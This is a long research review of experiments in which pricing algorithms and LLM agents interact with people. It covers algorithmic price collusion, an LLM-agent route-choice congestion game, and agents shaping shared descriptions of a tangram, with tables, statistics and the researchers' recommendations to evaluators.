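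Economists disagree about whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Werner found that undercutting would have been unprofitable in 81% of the two-firm runs and 63% of the three-firm runs, and interprets this as real collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) collects reasons to doubt this. Programs that cannot punish have also reached high prices in simulations. And when researchers matched trained programs with new partners, the extra profit from high prices fell from 85% of the possible maximum to about 20%, and recovered only in part as the programs kept learning. A good result in self-play may therefore reflect how two particular programs adapted to each other. The experiments that follow match programs with people as the unfamiliar partners.

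### Replacing people one at a time

Werner recruited 313 people for online sessions in May and June 2021, and 218 of them set prices. The other 95 made no decisions and collected the profits of a firm run by an algorithm, so that undercutting the algorithm took money from a real person, just as undercutting a human seller did. Everyone played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new people each time. Participants knew which firms used an algorithm but not what rule it followed.

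| Firms | Who sets the prices | Mean market price |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 people | 2.48 |
| Two | 1 person, 1 algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two | 2 algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three | 3 people | 1.86 |
| Three | 2 people, 1 algorithm | 1.32 |
| Three | 1 person, 2 algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three | 3 algorithms | 2.26 |

In two-firm markets, replacing one person with an algorithm had no detectable effect on the price (p = 0.84), while replacing both raised it by 60%. Werner notes that this pattern resembles data from German petrol stations, which a later section covers.

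With three firms, the price fell almost to the competitive level when one firm used an algorithm, then nearly doubled when a second did. The evidence for the increase is strong (p < 0.01), but the evidence for the drop is weaker (p = 0.07) because it comes from comparing seven independent groups of participants with seven others. If the drop is real, the price with one algorithm is outside the range between the all-human and all-algorithm prices, as the mixed result was on the narrow road.

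People colluded more as they gained experience. Groups of three people averaged 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 in their third, by which time trios of algorithms no longer had any advantage over them (p = 0.98). Pairs of people improved from 2.14 to 2.84 but stayed well below 3.97. Comparing algorithms only with beginners would have overstated the algorithms' advantage at colluding in three-firm markets.

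The figure of 2.26 for three algorithms averages 1,000 training runs, only about 1% of which produced the exact rule that people faced in the mixed markets. Three copies of that rule would charge 4 in every round. The right baseline for a person's effect on a group of these algorithms is therefore a price of 4, which the person brought down to 2.48.

### What people did against the algorithm

The averages conceal very different markets. From the prices in the last game, Werner estimated how many people followed each of a few simple strategies:

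| Strategy | Against one algorithm | Against two algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 61% | 48% |
| Charge 3 when the algorithm charges 4, then 1 when it charges 1 | 29% | 29% |
| Always charge 1 | 10% | 22% |

The second strategy is to take the whole market for one round, join in the punishment so that the algorithm returns to 4, and repeat. In a two-firm market this earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from always charging 4. With three firms it earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, which is more than the 80 from always charging 4. Yet the same share of people used this strategy in both markets, and the share who always charged 1, which earns only about 40 a round, was higher with three firms.

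A mean of 2.61 therefore combines markets that stayed at 4 with markets that moved back and forth between 3 and 1, and very few markets would have resembled the average.

When two people faced one algorithm, they also had to coordinate with each other, and they could not talk. To hold the price at 4, both had to charge 4 in the same round. If either charged 3, the algorithm cut its price to 1 and kept it there until both people had charged 1 in the same round. A few pairs managed to coordinate, but most settled at 1, which explains the price of 1.32.

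Werner also tested stricter algorithms in markets with one person and two algorithms. Prices were lower than with win-stay, lose-shift in all three games, even though the stricter algorithms punished for longer and nobody could profit by undercutting them, which in theory should have kept prices higher. Werner suspects that people found the longer punishments too complicated to understand, so the threat of punishment didn't persuade them to keep prices up.

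### An algorithm that raised prices

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, also made one of three firms an algorithm, but got the opposite result. They used a simpler game with two prices, 100 and 60. Each firm earns 800 if all three choose 100, and 480 if all three choose 60. A firm that is alone in choosing 60 earns 1,440.

Normann and Sternberg programmed their algorithm with a fixed rule rather than having it learn. The rule is a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. The algorithm starts with the high price. After that, it always chooses the high price if both rivals did so in the previous round, chooses it with a 50% chance if one of them did, and never chooses it if neither did. The researchers wanted a rule close to the fairly simple ones that much pricing software in online shops appears to follow.

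They ran the experiment with 309 participants, who played three games of at least 20 rounds. Some knew whether their market contained an algorithm. The rest knew only that there was a 50% chance of one. The table gives the share of decisions for the high price in the last game, leaving out the opening and closing rounds:

| | Composition known | Composition unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% | 22% |
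| Two people, one algorithm | 38% | 51% |

With the two columns combined, the algorithm significantly raised the share of high prices from the second game onwards. The four groups rank in the same order when only people's decisions are counted, so the algorithm's own choices are not the only reason for the increase.

Disclosure made no significant difference, whereas in the repeated game by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots lost their advantage once people knew about them. The algorithm had a clear effect among participants who didn't know the composition, but its effect among those who did was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between these two effects could also be due to chance, so the data are compatible both with disclosure weakening the effect and with disclosure doing nothing.

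Participants were poor at detecting the algorithm. At the end of the experiment, Normann and Sternberg paid those who had not been told their market's composition for guessing it accurately. Participants in all-human markets put the chance of an algorithm at 58% on average, while those who had faced one put it at 46%. Participants who had seen more rounds of failed coordination were more likely to suspect an algorithm, although the algorithm made coordination more common.

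Two differences may help explain why one algorithm raised prices here but lowered them in Werner's three-firm markets. First, the algorithms' rules require different amounts of agreement. When one person is willing to charge the high price and the other is not, the tit-for-tat algorithm returns to the high price half the time, while Werner's algorithm charges 1, as if both had been unwilling. People were less accommodating than the tit-for-tat algorithm. When one rival had charged the high price and the other the low one, they chose the high price in only 26% of cases. Second, the markets here had only two prices, which left fewer ways to miscoordinate. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

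All firms earned more in markets with a tit-for-tat algorithm, but the algorithm's owner earned significantly less than its human rivals, who could undercut the algorithm while it was still charging the high price. Each firm would therefore prefer a competitor to install the algorithm first.

*Competition Between Human and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Markets* (Schauer and Schnurr, 2022) compared two-firm markets with two people, two Q-learning algorithms, or one of each. Sellers could change their prices in near real time. In their preliminary findings, the mixed markets were the least collusive, whereas Werner's mixed two-firm markets matched the all-human ones. ERIM's abstract for a talk of the same title, on the same experiment, adds a condition in which the human seller gets advice from an AI system. With the advice, prices in mixed markets rose to the all-human level.

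A single algorithm among people can lower prices, raise them or leave them unchanged. The rule it follows and the number of people who have to coordinate with it seem to matter more than whether it is present.

### Letting people choose

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which firms would use an algorithm. Real sellers decide for themselves, and those who decline an algorithm may differ from those who accept one. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, by Normann, Rulié, Stypa and Werner, gave 300 participants that choice. They played five two-firm games with Werner's price rules and the same win-stay, lose-shift algorithm.

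A hundred of them had no algorithm available. Another hundred could hand all their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game. The last hundred could ask for its advice at the start of a game and then follow or ignore it in each round. To make the algorithm easy to understand, the researchers had everyone play 15 practice rounds against it first and showed those who could adopt it the average profits from Werner's experiment: 2,120 each if both sellers used it, 1,313 each if neither did, and, if only one did, 1,190 for the user and 1,577 for the rival.

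| | Adoption, first game | Adoption, last game | Price, first game | Price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm available | – | – | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation | 70% | 47% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Advice only | 86% | 77% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Across all games and both conditions, adoption ranged from 45% to 86%. People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could overrule it. In both conditions, fewer people used it as they gained experience.

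Full delegation raised prices at first. By the last game, both groups with access to the algorithm, whether for advice or full delegation, had lower prices than the group without it. The evidence for this gap is strong for the advice group (p = 0.002). For the full-delegation group, the gap is significant in a regression but not in a simpler test that compares ranks (p = 0.11). Much of the change came from the people without the algorithm, who got steadily better at colluding.

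**Undercutting.** When both sellers delegated, the price was always 4. But after the first game this happened in only about a quarter of the full-delegation markets, and in around half of them an algorithm faced a person. A seller's average profit per round depended on both choices:

| | Rival delegates | Rival prices by hand |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller delegates** | 120 | 57 |
| **Seller prices by hand** | 95 | 50 |

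On these averages, delegating is the better choice whatever the rival does. People still moved away from it, probably because of their experience when they delegated and met a person. In 44 of 127 mixed markets, the person followed the same cycle Werner saw, charging 3, then 1, then 3 again. Sellers who had delegated earned 21 a round in those markets and 90 in the other mixed markets. In the first game, 59% of those who delegated and met a person earned less than the average for two people pricing by hand. They could also see how much more their rival was making.

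With two firms, a person who sticks to the cycle earns 15 less a round than by cooperating, and costs the other seller 105. The researchers think that participants understood this after the instructions and practice rounds, and that many cared more about beating their opponent than about their own earnings. That fits Werner's finding that equally many people cycled whether or not it was profitable. Confusion would fit that finding too, but it is a less likely explanation here because participants had 15 practice rounds.

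Prices were also low when both sellers had declined to delegate. In the first game, these pairs charged 0.88 less than pairs who had no algorithm available, although people set the prices by hand in both cases. One likely cause is selection, because sellers who turned down a cooperative algorithm may have been more competitive. Another is that sellers often opened a game with a low price to test whether they were facing the algorithm, which ruined any chance of cooperation if the rival was a person. An experiment that assigns algorithms at random would not capture either effect.

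When participants could get pricing advice, both sellers chose to receive it in 62 to 72% of markets, but they did not always follow it. If they all had, the price would have been 4. Instead it was around 2.5, lower than the price people reached without advice.

The problems started after the first deviation. Suppose one seller undercuts the other, and the algorithm then recommends that both charge 1 for a round. One seller follows the recommendation, but the other charges 4 to try to end the punishment early. The algorithm recommends 4 only after two particular combinations of prices, and 1 and 4 is not one of them, so it recommends that both charge 1 again, which prolongs the punishment.

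When the algorithm recommended a price of 1, sellers charged more in 32 to 43% of cases, depending on the game. In markets where only one seller had the advice, punishment phases lasted three rounds on average instead of the intended one. The longest phase in any market with advice lasted 39 rounds. Even when the algorithm recommended returning to a price of 4 after the first punishment, only 37% of sellers complied.

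Advice from an algorithm can also lower prices in markets with three human sellers. In *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* (Hunold and Werner, 2025), an algorithm that recommended high prices and only mild punishment made markets more competitive. An algorithm that recommended a strategy with a credible punishment widened the range of results and made some markets more collusive.

### How the results compare with the theory

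Collina and colleagues cite the experiments by Werner, by Schauer and Schnurr, and by Normann and Sternberg as observations that their theorems help to explain. The comparison is less direct than it sounds. The theorems start with a market in which every seller uses an AI agent and ask what happens when one stops. Most of the experiments start with a market of people and ask what happens when one of them gets an algorithm. For Werner's mixed markets, the answer depends heavily on the starting point:

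| Mixed market | Price compared with all algorithms | Price compared with all people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person, 1 algorithm | 34% lower | 5% higher |
| 1 person, 2 algorithms | 38% lower | 33% higher |
| 2 people, 1 algorithm | 67% lower | 29% lower |

The three-firm rows use an all-algorithm price of 4, which is what copies of the selected rule would charge. If Werner's average of 2.26 is used instead, the price in the market with one person and two algorithms is 10% higher than the all-algorithm price, and that row no longer appears to support the theory.

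So people did bring prices down from the theory's starting point. The experiment with voluntary delegation had a similar result. Two delegating sellers always had a price of 4, and the profits in its mixed markets imply an average price of about 2.5, close to Werner's 2.61. Schauer and Schnurr's preliminary result is in the same direction. Normann and Sternberg never ran a market of algorithms alone, so their result cannot show whether adding people to one lowers prices. They concluded from their comparison with all-human markets that "we cannot rely on humans to discipline the collusive behavior of algorithms". This is compatible with the theorems, since one person can lower a price from the monopoly level and still leave it above what people would charge among themselves.

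The theory is worse at explaining why prices fall. It assumes that the person uses a no-regret strategy. Someone who always charges 4 alongside Werner's algorithm earns 120 a round, but would have earned 180 by charging 3 against the same prices. That regret of 60 a round never shrinks, so this is not a no-regret strategy. An estimated 61% of people in the last game played this way. They behaved like the shopkeeper who understands the threat, and the price in their markets did not fall.

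The people who cycled meet the condition. They earned 105 a round against an algorithm that alternated between 4 and 1, while the best constant price against that sequence, 3, would have earned 90. Those who always charged 1 earned 45 and would have done better by charging 3, so they don't meet it. By this reckoning, only about three in ten people who faced one algorithm behaved as the theorems require, but they were enough to lower the average considerably.

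All-human markets raise a similar doubt. For three no-regret sellers, the theorems cap prices at 41% of the monopoly price, or 1.64 in this game. The game allows only whole-number prices, which raises the cap to about 1.9. Werner's groups of three people averaged 2.40 in their last game, which is above the cap, but that game had only 11 rounds, and a no-regret strategy guarantees little in so few.

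### Algorithms that stop learning

Werner's algorithm and the one in the delegation experiment follow a rule that no longer changes, because learning during the experiment would have been impractical. With the value of β that Werner used for two firms, a Q-learning program still picks half its prices at random after 69 million rounds. At one price change every 15 minutes, those rounds would take nearly two thousand years, so a seller has to train such a program in a simulation before using it.

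People could therefore adapt to the algorithm, while the algorithm could only apply its fixed rule to what they did. A company whose profits kept rising and falling would presumably change the software. In the three-firm game, a second round of punishment would be enough to make the cycle unprofitable. That might not raise prices, given what happened when Werner tried stricter algorithms on people. Schauer and Schnurr planned for their algorithm to keep learning during a half-hour session, so their experiment is the closest of these to a market in which both sides adjust. None of the experiments tests agents that know who is pricing by hand, as the agents in Collina and colleagues' later theorems do.

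The experiments also use at most three firms, so they don't test the theorems in the large markets where one person should matter most. Larger markets may be hard to test because prices might not get high enough for the person to undermine them. People rarely manage to collude in groups of four or more, and Werner's algorithms already did much worse with three firms than with two.

Behaviour was still changing when the sessions ended. Werner's participants played 53 rounds in about half an hour, and prices in markets of three people were still rising in the last game. In Werner's extra sessions, which had six games instead of three, algorithms still had an advantage in two-firm markets but none over experienced people in three-firm markets. In the delegation experiment, the share of people who handed over their pricing fell from 70% to 47% over five games. If that share kept falling, most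 of those markets would eventually contain no algorithms, and prices would depend on whether the people in them could learn to trust each other again.

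## Experiments with people and AI agents sharing roads

Sellers in the pricing games earned most when they all charged the same high price, but commuters do best when they spread out, because each additional driver slows a road. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari of the University of Tokyo, describes a two-road game that they ran with AI agents only, with people only, and with both.

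### The game

Every morning, N commuters choose between two identical roads without seeing each other's choices. A road that carries n of them takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. The trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road.

If a share p of the commuters takes one road, that road takes 20 + 80p minutes and the other takes 20 + 80(1 − p). Weighting each time by the share of commuters who experience it gives the mean:

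p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80[p² + (1 − p)²] = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

The mean therefore depends only on how far the split is from even, and it rises with the square of that distance. A 60:40 split adds 1.6 minutes to the mean, while a 90:10 split adds 25.6. The researchers define the imbalance as the distance |p − ½| averaged over days, which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

The agents were 50 copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Each morning an agent received the rules, its own roads and travel times for the past five days, and a traffic message. The prompt also asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The researchers tried four messages, with ten runs of 60 days for each:

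| Daily message | Mean travel time (minutes) | Agents changing road each day |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | 66% |
| A tip naming yesterday's less-crowded road | 64 | 71% |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road and congest it | 95 | 7% |

Fifty agents tossing coins would average 60.8 minutes, so the agents did worse than chance with every message.

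### One warning, one crowded road

Without a report, nearly all the agents left the slow road each morning and made the other one slow. With the warning, about 96% of them used the same road day after day. Each agent seems to have expected the others to rush to the empty road, so they all stayed away from it. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

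If 47 agents take one road and 3 take the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switches alone becomes the fourth driver on the other road, which then takes 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Switching saves that agent 69 minutes, so the original split is not a Nash equilibrium. Commuters who take the empty road also face no punishment, unlike sellers who undercut colluding algorithms. Yet all ten groups were still on one road when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. In smaller groups of 20, an agent occasionally tried the empty road but typically went back the next day, despite its fast trip.

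The agents responded more to the current message than to habit. When the researchers replaced the warning with travel times on day 31, at least 96% of agents immediately chose the road that had been almost empty, which congested it. Mean travel times then fell to between 67 and 74 minutes over days 36 to 50. When the researchers instead replaced travel times with the warning, no agents took the recommended road on the first day.

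Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, travel took 71 minutes when all the agents saw only travel times, 65 minutes when five of them saw the warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 saw the warning. About 70% of agents that see travel times choose the less-crowded road, compared with about 4% of those that see the warning, so warning a minority of agents brings the group closer to an even split.

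### Other models and other prompts

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning with other models and settings. A run counts as stuck if the split is at least as uneven as 75:25 on average, no more than 20% of agents change road each day, and the same road stays busier for at least ten days in a row.

| Model and setting | Tip (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) | Stuck runs with the warning |
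|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, default reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 |

The count of stuck runs understates how poorly Claude Haiku did. Three of its five runs were not counted as stuck only because slightly more than 20% of agents changed road each day, and its travel times were already long with the tip alone.

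Neither a newer model nor more reasoning reliably solves the problem. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini, but the newer GPT-6 Luna did much worse with reasoning than without it. At its default setting, GPT-6 Luna got stuck on one road even without the warning. In every other setting, the warning made agents avoid the recommended road more, and the resulting delay ranged from about 3 to 29 minutes.

Small changes to the message could also affect travel time. One rewording of the warning left it at 95 minutes, while another reduced it to 83. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the mean from 95 to 86 minutes, but adding them to the bare tip raised the mean from 64 to 80.

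Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, found a similar sensitivity in another AI-only routing game. They described the same history to agents in eight ways. Agents came closer to equilibrium when they received a summary instead of the full transcript, their regret instead of their payoffs, and less information about what others had chosen. A result from one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with another.

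Ezaki and colleagues think the agents crowd together because copies of one model interpret a shared message in the same way. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They rewarded pairs of players for giving different answers to an open-ended prompt, such as one asking them to name a city. Copies of the same language model still gave the same answer 27% of the time on average, compared with 4% for pairs of people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies of the same model. Running the road game with several different models in one group would test the explanation more directly, but nobody has done this yet.

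### People on the same two roads

In the all-human version, 240 people recruited online played 40 days of the game in twelve rooms of twenty. They earned a bonus of up to £2 for short travel times. Six rooms saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the tip with the warning and averaged 61.8 minutes. Twenty people choosing routes by coin toss would average 62.0 minutes. With the same two messages, groups of twenty GPT-5.4-mini agents took 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

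Earlier language models also did worse than people at commuting. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested groups of fifteen on a more complicated road network in *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments*. Total travel time averaged 270 for people, 370 for GPT-3.5 and 339 for GPT-4. They kept people and agents in separate groups, so their experiment can't show how either responds to the other.

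People differed widely in how often they took the recommended road, even though the human rooms looked as if everyone in them was choosing at random. Some took it nearly every day and others almost never did. With the warning, the standard deviation of individuals' rates was 0.27, three times what would be expected if everyone had chosen at random with the same probability. These differences were stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between a person's rate in the first half of the game and in the second. The agents hardly differed, and 98 out of 100 took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of days.

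On an average day, 51% of people took the recommended road, so those who followed the recommendation and those who avoided it roughly cancelled out. This is a plausible reason why traffic in the rooms stayed balanced, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, and people choosing by coin toss would have balanced the traffic equally well.

The instructions also differed, because only the agents were told to think about how other drivers might react. That instruction may explain some of the gap between people and agents, but it can't explain all of it, because agents given the same instruction stayed near balance when they saw only the tip.

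### Five, ten or fifteen agents in a room of twenty

The mixed experiment used the tip and warning throughout, and the agents were again GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. People knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. The agents' prompt didn't mention people. There were eight rooms for each composition:

| Agents in the room | Room mean (minutes) | People's mean | Agents' mean | People taking the recommended road |
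|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 | – |

The agents barely responded to the presence of people, and took the recommended road at most 2% of the time on average. The people did adapt in rooms with ten and fifteen agents, where 64% and 62% of people, respectively, took the recommended road in days 2 to 5, rising to 87% and 95% in the last ten days. There was no such trend in rooms with five agents. The less crowded road kept changing in those rooms, so people had no consistently less crowded road to find.

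People may have adapted without understanding what the agents were doing. They changed road after 73% of slow days and 22% of fast ones, and someone who follows that habit will end up on whichever road the agents avoid. Their guesses about the agents fit this explanation. After the game, they guessed on average that 63% of players were AI when the actual figure was 25%, 67% when it was 50%, and 69% when it was 75%.

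In the rooms with fifteen agents, the travel times follow almost directly from the agents' behaviour. If all fifteen agents take one road and the five people take the other, the agents travel for 80 minutes and the people for 40. The observed means were 80.2 minutes for agents and 43.5 for people. Across the mixed rooms, 129 of the 240 people and none of the agents averaged less than 60 minutes.

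An AI agent, like a person, may benefit from a crowd of similar agents if it differs from them. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had eleven agents repeatedly choose between two sides and rewarded those on the less popular one. Some agents ran on a stronger Gemini model and the rest on a weaker one. A single strong agent had a small and uncertain advantage, but when six of the eleven were strong, they did worse than the weak ones. This small pilot included no people, but it suggests that a few agents running on a different model might also have found the empty road in the Tokyo experiment, which had no rooms that would test this.

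### Predicting a mixed room from the pure ones

Travel time depends on the square of the imbalance. An evaluator who has only the all-human and all-agent results, 61.8 and 96 minutes, could average them to predict 79 minutes for a room with ten agents, but that would ignore the squared relationship.

A better method is to average the choices first. If people keep taking the recommended road 51% of the time and agents 3%, then 27% of the room will take it. The imbalance would then be 0.23, for which the formula gives a mean of 68 minutes. The actual imbalance was 0.09, and the actual mean was 61.9 minutes.

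| Agents | Time predicted by averaging times | Time predicted by averaging choices | Actual time | Imbalance predicted by averaging choices | Actual imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 62 | 61.3 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 79 | 68 | 61.9 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 87 | 80 | 71.0 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The times predicted from choices leave out day-to-day variation, which would add a minute or two at most. The remaining error comes mainly from assuming that people act the same way in mixed rooms as in all-human rooms. Using a human proxy that was fitted to the all-human rooms and can't learn during the game would repeat this mistake.

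Averaging choices can understate the imbalance as well as overstate it. In the AI-only groups where five of twenty agents got the warning, the predicted imbalance was 0.03 and the actual imbalance was 0.14. An evaluator therefore can't fix the method by adjusting every prediction in the same direction.

There is also a limit to how much people can compensate. If all K agents in a room of twenty take the same road, the imbalance is at least K/20 − ½. With up to ten agents, people can in principle balance the roads completely. With fifteen, the lowest possible imbalance is 0.25, which means an average travel time of 70 minutes, and the observed averages were within about a minute of that. This is why going from five agents to ten added less than a minute to the room's average travel time, while going from ten to fifteen added nine. An evaluator who tested only rooms with at most half agents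 would have seen little sign of this larger delay.

### Counting rooms instead of people

The 480 participants in the two human studies made thousands of choices, but each person's travel time depended on the other nineteen players in the room, so their results weren't independent. The researchers therefore compared rooms, using one imbalance value for each.

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction for studies that assign whole groups to a treatment. Such a study needs more participants than one that assigns individuals, by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the group size and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike members of the same group are. With groups of 20 and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 240 people in twelve rooms would provide about as much information as 123 independent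 people. Adding rooms usually helps more than adding people to each room.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) concludes that a group of interacting AI agents is also a single observation, however many agents it contains. In the experiment, copies of one model talked to each other about a budget for 30 rounds. Afterwards, their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted more than those of copies that had the same instructions but had not talked.

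Ignoring this can make evidence look far stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues report a test of total travel time with 3,196 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 3,200 observations. Their experiment had only twenty groups, five for each of four kinds of player, and each player made 160 choices. The test therefore treats the 160 observations from each group as independent. People may really have outperformed the older GPT models, but the tiny p-values overstate how certain that is.

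Ezaki and colleagues arranged their 24 mixed rooms in eight blocks, each with one room of every composition. For each block, they subtracted the imbalance with five agents from the imbalance with fifteen and halved the result, which gives the increase per five extra agents. In the first block this is (0.261 − 0.063)/2 = 0.099. All eight increases were positive, and they averaged 0.095.

If composition made no difference, each block's result would be as likely to be negative as positive. The signs of eight results can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and only the all-positive combination gives an average as high as 0.095. The p-value is therefore 1/256, or 0.004, the lowest possible with eight blocks.

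This calculation assumes that the blocks are independent, which is doubtful because the researchers recruited people for several blocks at the same time. They planned to recruit for the blocks in pairs, and treating each pair as one unit leaves 16 combinations and a p-value of 0.0625. Some rooms failed to form or stopped because of a server fault, and the later sessions that filled these gaps linked more blocks together. Accounting for those links leaves only two separate groups of blocks and a p-value of 0.25. Both p-values are again the lowest possible, so no result could have passed these stricter checks at the 5% level. A two-sided version of this test needs at least six groups to reach that level (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*).

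The order in which the rooms filled was also related to their mix of people and agents, but this probably matters little for the main result. When fifteen agents take the same road, the imbalance must be at least 0.25, and no room with five agents exceeded 0.091. Recruitment order could more easily have affected how people behaved, but their preference for the empty road grew within each room over 40 days, which is hard to attribute to when they were recruited.

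Comparisons with the all-human and AI-only groups are weaker. The all-human rooms ran about a week before the first mixed ones, and many of the AI-only runs took place in August. The researchers had planned to run new all-human rooms alongside the mixed ones but dropped them before recruitment began. The rise from 51% to 65% of people taking the recommended road, for example, could partly reflect a different set of participants.

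### What the researchers recommend to evaluators

Ezaki and colleagues recommend testing whole populations of agents, because choices that look reasonable individually can combine to produce poor results. Avoiding a road that everyone else is about to join is sensible, and an evaluator testing one agent would probably count it as good judgement. Their experiments with rooms that mixed people and agents suggest also varying the share of people, including shares below one half.

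They also recommend varying both what agents are told and which agents are told it. An evaluation that uses a single message can't measure the effect of either. Adding one sentence to the message raised the same agents' time from 64 minutes to 95, and giving it to a quarter of a group had a very different effect from giving it to everyone.

The third recommendation is to report outcomes separately for people and agents. In the rooms with fifteen agents, the mean travel time of 71 minutes was a large improvement on the 96 minutes of an all-agent room, but people averaged 43.5 minutes and agents 80.2. If users bear the consequences of their agents' decisions, those who delegate bear most of the congestion. One of them could take back the decision and join the five people on the other road, which would then take 44 minutes. People who don't delegate do better, as they did when household agents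 shifted their electricity use.

That advantage depends on the agents' goal. *Social impact of CAVs* (2024) simulates connected and automated vehicles, which can coordinate their routes before setting off. A centrally coordinated fleet of these vehicles shares two routes with human drivers who each try to do the best for themselves. Depending on the goal the fleet's operator chooses, the human drivers either benefit or are systematically worse off, and traffic in the city as a whole can become more or less efficient.

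## Experiments on shared language, new ideas and bargaining

People choosing between the two roads gained by choosing differently from the AI agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead studied a game in which players earn more by choosing the same words as their partner.

### One shape, forty rounds

Each group had 24 players, who all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure built from a few flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the players at random, and each wrote one English sentence describing the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentence and a similarity score, which determined their pay. Nobody suggested any wording or addressed the whole group, so a common description could develop only through these paired exchanges. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can also process images. The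 people came from Chinese universities and knew that their group might include AI agents.

To calculate the score, a program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical sentences score 1, and the score falls as the lists diverge. A group's agreement is the average score over all 276 pairs of players in the last round.

| Agents | People | Agreement | Compared with people alone | Pairs with one person and one agent |
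|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 | – | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | 8% higher | 23% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | 23% lower | 46% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | 14.5% lower | 52% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | 4% higher | 39% |

Some of this dip would appear even if nobody adapted. If people described the figure one way and agents another, pairs of the same kind would agree and mixed pairs wouldn't. Average agreement would then be lowest with twelve agents, when mixed pairs are most common, just as crashes on the narrow road peaked when half the drivers were agents. But the players must also have influenced each other, because agreement was lowest with eight agents and was high with eighteen, when there were still many mixed pairs.

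To see who adapted to whom, Chen and colleagues measured how far each player had moved towards the other side's average starting position by the last round. In groups with three agents, the agents moved further than the people (0.82 compared with 0.58), but with so few agents the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.135). In every group with more agents, people moved significantly further than agents.

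Groups with similar agreement could therefore end up with very different descriptions, and an evaluator who measured only agreement would have missed the difference. With three agents, typical words in the final descriptions were "rabbit" and "sit". With eighteen, they were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Another language model rated how much each description compared the figure to something in the real world, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with eighteen. People in the group with eighteen agents also agreed less with the final description when asked afterwards, although they had helped to produce it.

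### How the agents pulled people towards their wording

The agents started with much more similar wording than the people did, presumably because they were copies of one model, and they also changed it less. Chen and colleagues measured persistence as the similarity between a player's sentences in consecutive rounds, and adoption as how far a player moved towards a partner's wording. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did. In the last 20, people's persistence rose by 0.143 and agents' by only 0.059. People who met several agents in a row kept seeing much the same sentence, while agents received a different one from each person they met.

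The researchers also separated the agents' influence on wording from their influence on ideas. They took the words that survived through the last five rounds and checked whether agents or people had used them more when they first appeared. They did the same for clusters of descriptions with similar content. The two resulting scores adjust for the number of agents, so 50% means agents and people contributed equally per head. Dividing the score for ideas by the score for words gives a ratio that is above 1 when agents shaped ideas more than wording. The ratio was 0.60 with eight agents, 1.24 with twelve and 1.27 with eighteen.

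Three further groups, each with eight agents and sixteen people, tested whether the agents' behaviour caused these results:

| Eight agents in a group of 24 | Agreement | Ratio of ideas to words |
|---|---|---|
| Original agents | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate their partner's wording | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.483 | 1.30 |
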